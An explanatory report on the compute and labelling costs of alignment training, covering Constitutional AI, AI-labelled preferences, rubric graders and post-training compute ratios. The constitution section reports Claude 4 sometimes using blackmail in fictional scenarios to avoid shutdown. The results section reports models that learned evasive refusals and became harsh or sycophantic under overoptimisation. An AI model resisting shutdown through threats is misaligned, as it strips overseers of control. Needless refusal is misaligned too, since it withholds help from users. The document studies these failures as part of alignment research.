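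The table leaves out two uses of compute. A model wrote about 1.1 million of the prompts, which would add roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 1,000 tokens each. The helpful model that writes the critiques also needs its own RLHF run. If that run were as long as the final one, the total would rise to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.6% of pretraining compute. A developer that already has a helpful model can skip that run.

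Everything before reward-model training takes 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the reward model and the loop together take 6.6 × 10²⁰. By this estimate, the constitutional steps roughly double the compute of ordinary RLHF. Most of the added compute goes to repeated reading for critiques and revisions. The worked examples in this step are the same every time, so the software could process them once and store the results, which would cut the step from 4.1 × 10²⁰ to about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Storing results would save less on the judgments, because the software draws new principles for the worked examples in each one.

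The extra steps also require slow, token-by-token generation of about 290 million tokens, compared with 164 million in the loop. But none of these calls has to wait for the policy to update between batches, so a company can run them in large batches whenever chips are free. That should make their chip time easier to limit than that of rollouts.

### What people still do

Constitutional AI removes one kind of human work, comparing answers for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had collected about 44,000 such comparisons for their earlier RLHF models. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model in conversation and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two answers.

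| Item | Earlier RLHF work | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons for harmlessness | About 44,000 | None |
| Human comparisons for helpfulness | About 118,000 | 135,296 |
| Harmful prompts written by people | Yes | 42,496 |
| Critiques and revisions by a model | None | 1,462,648 |
| Comparisons by a model | None | 182,831 |
| Reinforcement-learning loop | Yes | Yes |

Crowdworkers trying to provoke a model wrote the 42,496 harmful prompts, which served as examples for the model that wrote the other 140,335. So the method removed the verdicts but still relied on people to think up attacks. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples, and judged the finished models.

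When a model takes over the comparisons from people, the task starts to count in any compute-based measure of alignment work, even if the company now spends less on it. By the estimate above, the judgments take about 4% of the procedure's compute. Changing a principle in the second list would mean repeating the judgments, the reward-model training and the loop.

### Results

Bai and colleagues tested the models in open-ended conversations. At each turn, a crowdworker wrote a message, two models each answered it, and the crowdworker chose one of the answers. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models from various points in training. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. On this scale, people prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

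The main comparison models were two RLHF models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the supervised stage alone, the constitutional model was less helpful than both. It was less harmful than the helpfulness-only model but more harmful than the other. After reinforcement learning, it was significantly less harmful than both. Adding written reasoning to the judgments seemed to make the model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

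In a memo on the method, Anthropic (2023) calls this a win-win result, in which the constitutional models were both more helpful and more harmless than models trained with standard RLHF. However, the comparison was not quite even, because the RLHF model was trained to a different standard from the one used in the test. Crowdworkers in the earlier project had often rewarded evasive refusals, and the RLHF model learned to be evasive from their harmlessness labels. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the question and explained its objections. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction probably lowered the RLHF model's scores.

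The results show that a model's judgments can replace human labels for harm in training a harmless assistant that rarely evades questions. The experiment didn't compare AI labels with human labels gathered under the same instructions, so the results don't show that AI labels are better. The sets of AI and human labels it used also differed in size, and the constitutional policy started reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model, while the RLHF policies started from a pretrained one.

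A second measure depended less on the instruction about evasiveness. The team trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, then applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. The helpfulness-only model became more harmful as reinforcement learning went on, while the constitutional models and the RLHF model trained on both kinds of labels became less harmful. The researchers warn that people may use such a scale differently.

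Constitutional models given too much reinforcement learning became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. This is another case of overoptimisation, here against a reward model trained partly on AI labels.

### Constitutions in training since 2025

Anthropic's current practice differs greatly from the 2022 experiment. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic uses this constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes documents that teach the constitution, conversations where it might apply, and answers that fit it. Claude also ranks possible answers. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it.

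*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this works. The researchers wanted to prevent failures like those of Claude 4, which sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. After pretraining, the model first learns to predict text about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about well-behaved AIs. It then learns from conversations with carefully written answers, and finally from reinforcement learning in varied situations. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

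The second part still uses critique and revision. To build a set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote it. With the rewrite, about 1% of the trained model's actions in the test scenarios were misaligned, compared with 19% without it.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Three million tokens of advice conversations did as well on those tests as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. Adding more documents about the constitution did help, however. Training on over 300 million tokens of them cut the blackmail rate from above 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million.

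Even 350 million tokens is about 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Writing the documents can take far more compute than training on them, because the writing model reads the entire constitution each time. If the constitution is 35,000 tokens long and a document is 2,500, about the average length of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used, then drafting and rewriting one document means processing about 77,500 tokens, or 31 for each token of finished text. At 2N per token processed, that is 62N per finished token, about ten times the 6N for training on it. Writing several documents in one call or storing the processed constitution would lower the figure. Even without these savings, writing the documents and training on them would take under 0.03% of the compute for pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, if the writing model were the same size as the model being trained.

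Training on these documents looks like pretraining, since the model predicts text. A count of reinforcement learning compute alone would leave it out, and a company could reasonably classify it as mid-training.

Other developers also use AI feedback. NVIDIA, for example, has trained models on a mix of human preferences and AI feedback. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes AI feedback as a default method in post-training and Constitutional AI as the example that started the field. Feedback models now commonly output their reasoning before choosing a response.

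Many developers also write a rubric for each prompt, which lists what a good answer should contain, often with a weight for every item. A model then grades answers against the rubric. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers no program can check. They can also greatly increase the compute needed for scoring, because the grader has to run on every rollout, while the feedback model in the 2022 method ran only before the loop began.

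Suppose a grader reads a 1,000-token answer and a 500-token rubric, then writes 500 tokens of reasoning. A grader the same size as the policy would use 4N FLOP per rollout token, twice as much as a reward model. A grader ten times as large would use 40N, four times the 10N used by everything else in a GRPO loop.

How much compute companies devote to such training remains unclear. Neither Anthropic's announcement of the constitution nor the account by Kutasov and colleagues gives a total in FLOP or GPU-hours, the size of the models or the number of rollouts. The published token counts describe the document and conversation datasets, and training on these probably takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was the largest item in the 2022 estimate, but the compute it takes for current Claude models is unknown. Lambert contrasts the published research with the more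 opaque practices of other companies.

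## What do feedback, staff and experiments add to the bill?

The FLOP counts so far cover only the training of a finished model. A developer also pays people to write and compare answers, pays researchers and engineers to build the system, and uses computing power on experiments that never become a product. For InstructGPT, these other costs were probably several times the computing cost of the final run.

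### Human labels

InstructGPT used about 13,000 written answers and about 33,000 rankings, which supplied between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers each ranking contained. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, annotators wrote 27,540 answers and made more than 1.4 million separate comparisons. Meta stopped collecting written answers because tens of thousands of good ones were enough, but it kept buying comparisons in weekly batches.

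Neither company published its labelling bill. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated from a Google Cloud price list that paying a person to compare two short summaries cost $0.67. At that price, 1.4 million comparisons come to a little under $1 million. Meta probably paid more, since its annotators also had to write the prompts. The computing can be far cheaper. The earlier example of an RLHF run, with four 70-billion-parameter models and one billion rollout tokens, would cost about $8,000 on chips that average 100 trillion operations per second and rent for $2 an hour each.

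Since then, demand has moved from simple comparisons towards whole tasks with their own grading rules, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese data suppliers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes one such project, run by the data company Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. One of them found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

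Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Paying a contractor $45 an hour for a three-hour task would therefore cost the AI company about $200, and three hours of an attorney's time would cost about $1,800. Chinese prices are similar. 虎嗅 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of work.

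Training on such a task costs much less than buying it. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter policy writes 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a grader of the same size marks them against the criteria. At 14N per token, with no reward model or value model, that takes 6.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 35 cents of chip time at the rates above. The developer could repeat this hundreds of times before the chip time cost as much as the person's work.

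For the largest companies as a whole, the proportions are reversed. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it ($560 million) from developers of large models. OpenAI alone expects to spend $50 billion on compute this year, three times its 2025 figure, according to its president's testimony, cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing. Mercor has several large competitors, but the whole market would have to be dozens of times Mercor's size to match the $25 billion that OpenAI would spend on compute in half a year.

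Human data may add proportionally more to the bill for smaller developers. The six largest Chinese AI labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Split equally, that would be about $83 million each. By comparison, MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research compute in roughly the year to autumn 2025.

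Buying data also creates computing work. 虎嗅 reports that model developers now test whether purchased data helps by training with and without it, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor. Those test runs are part of the cost of feedback, but they aren't included in the released model's FLOP count.

### Labels from a model

Lee and colleagues came much closer to comparing AI labels with human labels on equal terms than the Constitutional AI experiment of 2022 did. They trained pairs of models on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. Both models in a pair learned from comparisons of the same answers, but people labelled the comparisons for one model and the large version of Google's PaLM 2 labelled them for the other. The policies and reward models all started from the extra-small version of PaLM 2.

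For each pair of answers, the labelling model gave probabilities to "1" and "2", much as in Constitutional AI. For summaries and helpfulness, it first wrote out its reasoning. The researchers ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results, because the order affects a model's choice. When they swapped the answers, the large model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the extra-small one in 56%.

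Human evaluators then compared the trained models with the starting model, which had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made answers longer, and people tend to prefer longer answers, so the team also estimated what the results would be if the answers were equally long.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
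| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Answers judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 64% | 78% | 91% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, neither significantly different from an even split. The model trained on AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain in summarising for both kinds of label, so reinforcement learning improved the summaries less than the raw win rates suggest.

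The price estimate for an AI label assumes 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning, at what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023, with each comparison run in both orders:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

The human label costs $0.67 because a person reads 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. At these prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset costs about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. Lee and colleagues say they left out the costs of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling. They also seem to charge for reading the prompt only once for each order in which the two summaries are shown, although in the method they describe, the model reads it again after writing its reasoning. Counting that second reading raises the AI price to about 11 cents, which is still about a sixth of the human price.

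The researchers also tried a variant without a reward model. During reinforcement learning, an ordinary language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The software averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. If the model splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, for example, the average before rescaling is 7.5. This variant avoids a weakness of the usual method, whose reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

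Evaluators preferred the directly scored summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained the usual way with a labeller of the same small size. When they compared the two trained models' summaries, they chose the directly scored ones 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. In the helpfulness test, the same model was both the scorer and the starting policy, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons with it.

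Direct scoring eliminates the labelling and the reward-model training, but the scorer must score every rollout, as a rubric grader does, so Lee and colleagues used the extra-small model to save compute. A labeller that runs only before the RL loop can be much larger, and larger models give better labels. The extra-small model matched people's choices about summaries 62.7% of the time and the large one 78.0%, while people agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time on the same dataset.

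However, more compute does not always produce better labels. When the team sampled 16 lines of reasoning for each comparison and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Adding AI labels to human ones did not help either. A model trained on both won 71% of comparisons with the starting model, and one trained on human labels alone won 74%, a difference that was not significant.

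That last result is a little surprising, because the two kinds of label have different faults. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as biased but not very noisy. A developer can average out noise by collecting more labels, but this doesn't reduce a bias that the labels share. Some developers therefore send difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points to newer methods that use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI ones. Human labels would then be a small share of all labels but possibly still most of the cost.

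### A stronger teacher

AI labels usually come from a stronger model than the one being trained, so the weaker model might learn just as much by imitating the stronger model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., NeurIPS 2024) tested this on open models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek.

One study used a popular set of prompts whose stored answers came from GPT-3.5. In the usual procedure, the researchers fine-tuned a model on those answers for 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the other 90%. The feedback stage often raised the model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But when the researchers replaced GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's and used only fine-tuning, the result matched or beat the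 whole procedure for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers for fine-tuning and supplied the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The test favoured AI feedback because the model that gave the preferences also judged the final answers to 805 instructions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a weak model doesn't produce answers good enough to be worth reinforcing. They illustrate this with an artificial problem of 100 possible actions, in which a teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of quality and a student's on the 40th. Feedback on its own choices improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

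Their finding also affects the cost. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but for a model, comparing may take more computation because it has to read both. At the GPT-4 prices above, writing a 300-token answer to a 100-token question costs about 2 cents. Reading the question and two such answers, once in each order, costs about 4 cents, not counting any instructions or reasoning.

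Sharma and colleagues studied how well models follow instructions, and they caution against applying their result to human feedback or to broader aims such as safety. The result also has little relevance to a company whose best model is already the strongest available, because it has no better teacher to imitate. Lee and colleagues found that a model became more helpful using its own scores, an improvement that cannot have come from a stronger teacher. Still, for many open models of that period, a stage of training that looked like alignment work in a compute log may have added nothing beyond what ordinary fine-tuning on better answers would have provided.

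### The three alignment taxes

The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, describes three "taxes" that alignment can impose. A performance tax is ability that a model loses through alignment, such as InstructGPT's lower scores on some language tests. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payments to labellers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it.

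Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs at the time of use to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to attempt every task twice, the tax is 100%. (The essay's figure for four attempts on a tenth of tasks is 40%, but by the same rule it should be 30%, since the first attempt is not extra.) The tax applies to every answer a company serves, so for a popular model even a small percentage could cost more than the whole alignment run. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of a similar size, and Leike thought they would still prefer it even if OpenAI used a lot of extra compute to run the unaligned ones.

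The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months, spent collecting prompts and labels, training each model and testing the result. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could reuse much of the code and data and get a fairly good model in three months.

Leike's "pretty rough" guess at the development tax is that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The gap between InstructGPT's development cost and its training compute is even wider than these percentages suggest, because GPT-3's development cost included much more than its pretraining run.

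Most of the difference comes from costs that do not depend on the size of the model. A team has to write the RLHF software, recruit and supervise labellers, and work out what counts as a good answer, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. Suppose a model costs 100 units to develop, and aligning it takes 8 units of fixed work and 2 of computing, or 10% in all. For a model that costs ten times as much, the same fixed work and ten times the computing add up to 28 units out of 1,000, or 2.8%. For a model that costs a tenth as much, the total is 8.2 units out of 10, or 82%.

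A falling percentage can mean that models have become more expensive while the alignment work has stayed the same. Leike expects companies to do more than the fixed minimum as models become more valuable, for example by employing a larger alignment team, but the size of the training run does not show whether a company has done so. The 5% to 20% range is one insider's guess about a model from early 2022, and OpenAI has published no accounts to confirm it.

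### Experiments and staff

Before a company trains the model that it will release, it also pays for computing to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that it then abandons. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training their released models, including post-training. Figures were available for two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, because both went public in January 2026.

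| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its FLOP by the speed that the chips probably achieved, then multiplying the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They assumed that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The cost of reinforcement learning is therefore uncertain even when its FLOP count is known, since the same computation costs four times as much at 5% of maximum speed as at 20%.

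These shares are approximate. MiniMax's depends heavily on a single video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the estimate falls to about 12%. Z.ai's R&D figure includes only computing that it bought from other companies, so the true share is lower if Z.ai also did research on its own machines. All three shares also measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. Even with these corrections, final runs were probably still a minority at OpenAI, but that figure is from 2024 and may not describe the company now.

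If final runs take a tenth of R&D spending, the compute used for RLHF in those runs is a poor measure of total alignment spending. Suppose RLHF took 5% of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs, or $24 million. If alignment researchers used only 2% of the remaining $4.5 billion on experiments, that would add $90 million, nearly four times as much. A company could double its alignment research without changing the ratio of RLHF compute to pretraining compute in any model it released.

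Staff also add to the cost. Epoch AI has compiled the total expenses of three developers in 2025, including pay in shares. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections and do not separate staff costs from other expenses.

| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
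| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

For each dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai 39 cents. These figures cover all employees, including those in sales and administration. Staff may cost more relative to compute in alignment research, because reading a model's answers or writing a constitution takes many hours of work and little computing. No company in the table reports staff costs for alignment separately.

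Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion, so computing and infrastructure made up more than half. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

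These totals include both research and serving customers. Based on the figures in the table, R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still held, R&D compute would have cost about $6 billion in the third quarter, and 1% of it would be $60 million, more than a tenth of what all model developers together paid Mercor in half a year. Anthropic also told investors that it currently pays significantly more for compute on short-term contracts than under its multi-year deals, so the same training run can cost more or less depending on which contract supplied the chips.

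## How large has this training been next to pretraining?

Post-training InstructGPT in 2022 took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. By December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was reporting a ratio above 10% for its newest model. Most of the growth seems to come from teaching models to solve problems and operate software, but few developers publish a separate figure for RLHF or constitutional training.

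### The early figures

Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two stages used 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of the pretraining compute.

The team did not break down its figure of 60 petaflop/s-days into rollouts, scoring and updates, but its settings allow a rough estimate. The run used 256,000 rollouts and mixed in eight passages of pretraining text for each. If every passage filled the limit of about 2,000 tokens, the policy trained on 4.1 billion tokens of pretraining text. That takes 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (4.1 × 10⁹) = 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 50 petaflop/s-days. If each prompt and its rollout together filled the same limit, generating the rollouts, running the reference model and updating the policy would take about 10 more,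 bringing the total close to the reported 60.

These lengths are upper limits, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that about five-sixths of the compute in the best-known figure for RLHF went to predicting pretraining text, which the team had added to protect the model's test scores. The reinforcement learning itself would then have taken about 0.3% of pretraining compute. Training the 6-billion-parameter reward model took at most about 0.25 petaflop/s-days, too little to matter much here.

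InstructGPT's share would be larger in chip time than in FLOP because generation is slow, but even tripled, it would be only about 5%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

Post-training took an even smaller share of compute for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000, or 0.2% of the $5.3 million cost of pretraining. Counting everything after the main run as post-training would raise the ratio to 4.7%, nearly all of it from the extension to longer texts.

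These figures cover only the official training runs, not earlier research or ablations, which are test runs that change or remove one component to see whether it matters. Failed attempts at post-training would not raise the ratio much. Three of them, each using as much compute as the final run, would bring it to 0.75%.

DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 series, which had developed that ability through its own reinforcement learning. The 5,000 hours cover only DeepSeek-V3, so they appear to leave out that model's training, which is probably a more important omission. A developer can keep the computing used for a model's post-training low by doing the heavy reinforcement learning on a different model.

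### Projects that publish costs by stage

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases its Olmo models along with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage of training took for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, or 19% as long. Both figures include time lost to crashes, and the 9 days also include evaluations and trials of different settings. The breakdown lists no time for generating synthetic training examples, and it leaves out the smaller models on which the team developed its methods.

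Counting days overstates the size of post-training, because it often used only part of the cluster. Pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on all 1,024, and two shorter stages added about 2.5 days, for a total of roughly 1.04 million GPU-hours. For fine-tuning, the team ran four trials at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took 37,000 GPU-hours in all. Each DPO trial used 64 chips for at most 18 hours, or 1,152 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning lasted about five days. If it used 224 chips, as a later continuation did, it took 27,000 GPU-hours. With four DPO trials, post-training totals about 68,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of pretraining. Evaluation, repairs and idle chips would account for the rest of the nine days.

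After Olmo 3's first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This took 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of pretraining, more than all the earlier post-training runs combined. A single DPO trial took about 0.1%. Because DPO was the stage that trained on preference comparisons, Olmo 3 is one of the few models for which the compute used for preference training can be measured separately. Alignment was not the main purpose of this stage, since the team chose its pairs of answers to extend the model's reasoning and prepare it for reinforcement learning.

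*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier paper from the same institute, describes the post-training of a 405-billion-parameter model on 256 chips. During reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, 16 chips generated answers and the other 240 did the training. The team used a value model of only 8 billion parameters to save computation, but still ended this stage early for lack of compute. They thought more training might have improved the model further.

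Reinforcement learning can be a small part of post-training, even in 2026. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours for a model specialising in Indian languages. Its developers continued the pretraining of an existing model for about 35,000 GPU-hours, then used about 17,200 for fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was only 4% of post-training. Post-training as a whole used 51% as many GPU-hours as the continued pretraining, but the ratio to all pretraining must be lower, because the list doesn't include the original model's pretraining.

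That list also excludes discarded runs, retries, ablations and the computation for translating text. These omissions can be large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that the first one to three runs will fail and recommends setting aside an extra 20–30% of compute for them. Checking progress can also take a lot of time. For a model that searches for information over many turns, one full validation can take more than an hour, while a training step takes about 50 seconds. Validating too often can add 40–70% to the running time. Failed runs and frequent validation together could roughly double the chip time of a run, so a count like Olmo's, which includes such overhead, is not directly comparable with a count of successful runs alone.

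### The rise since 2025

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little computation in post-training. It reports that DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, and that performance kept improving as the budget grew.

The size of that budget depends on what DeepSeek means by pretraining. DeepSeek-V3.2 started from an earlier model and processed another 946 billion tokens before post-training. If DeepSeek means the original pretraining, and that took as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times what DeepSeek reported for post-training a year earlier. If it means only the additional tokens, 10% is about 17,000 GPU-hours at DeepSeek-V3's training speed. The larger figure seems more likely, because DeepSeek presents the budget as unusually high for an open model.

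DeepSeek also gives no breakdown showing whether the 10% budget includes its specialist models or the preparation of practice tasks. It first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then produced training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. Other models built the practice tasks and tested whether they were solvable.

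Small developers now run reinforcement learning on a scale that would have been unusual in 2024. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a model that the company trained from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 144 chips for 18 days. That is about 62,000 GPU-hours, more than 12 times DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training, although the chips were not the same type. RadixArk calls its compute budget limited. The run used only 1,200 tasks, or about 52 GPU-hours per task, and a single session could be a million tokens long. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of long computer tasks, rose from 5.6% to 12.0%.

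Lambert (2026) writes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that in just 18 months, post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress in leading models. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) adds that full post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for groups with modest resources, as pretraining had by early 2023.

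The table puts the disclosed figures side by side. GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1 and DaisyRose-27B are calculated from the number of chips and days.

| Model | Date | Unit | Pretraining | Post-training | Ratio | What the post-training contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 64.9 | 1.8% | Fine-tuning, RLHF and added pretraining text |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
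| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Late 2025 | Days | 47 | 9 | 19% | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning, trials and evaluations |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra training only | Late 2025 | GPU-hours | 1,040,000 | 113,000 | 11% | Reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Cost | Not given | Not given | Over 10% | Reasoning, agent and human-alignment training |
| Indian-language reasoning model | October 2026 | GPU-hours | 35,000, continued pretraining only | 18,000 | 51% of continued pretraining | Fine-tuning and a short reinforcement-learning run |
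| DaisyRose-27B | November 2026 | GPU-hours | Not given | 62,000 | Unknown | Reinforcement learning on agent tasks |

Some of the ratios compare arithmetic, others chip time or calendar time, so they don't form a single trend. The best comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, since the same company reported both. Even if the true ratio for DeepSeek-V3 was several times the published one, the ratio for DeepSeek-V3.2 was still much higher.

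### What the added compute trains

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it referred to a "post-training alignment process". Lambert traces the wider use of "post-training" to that release. At the time, a reader could reasonably treat post-training and alignment as nearly the same thing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model released in January 2025, lists the model's reinforcement learning prompts by subject. The mathematics, code, science and logic prompts are tasks whose results can be checked. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, score the general prompts, which include creative writing, factual questions and role-play.

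Preference training accounts for almost half of the prompts, but reasoning answers are much longer. The table below therefore weights each subject by the average length of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning examples. This assumes that the model's answers during reinforcement learning had similar lengths and that every prompt received the same number of answers.

| Subject | Prompts | Share of prompts | Average tokens per example | Estimated share of tokens |
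|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 18% | 6,094 | 30% |
| Code | 17,000 | 12% | 7,436 | 24% |
| Science | 22,000 | 15% | 4,929 | 21% |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10% | 2,739 | 8% |
| General | 66,000 | 45% | 1,420 | 18% |

On these assumptions, the general prompts account for 18% of the tokens. Much of that training improves ordinary product quality, such as writing a better story. About 12,000 of the prompts, less than a tenth, concern harmlessness. The fine-tuning data is weighted even more towards reasoning. General examples make up 22% of its 805,000 samples but only 6% of its tokens.

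GPU-hours also leave out some of the computing for checkable tasks, because ordinary processors do the checking. Running a program against its tests needs no GPU memory, but it can be slow, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled it alongside the GPU work to keep it from adding delay.

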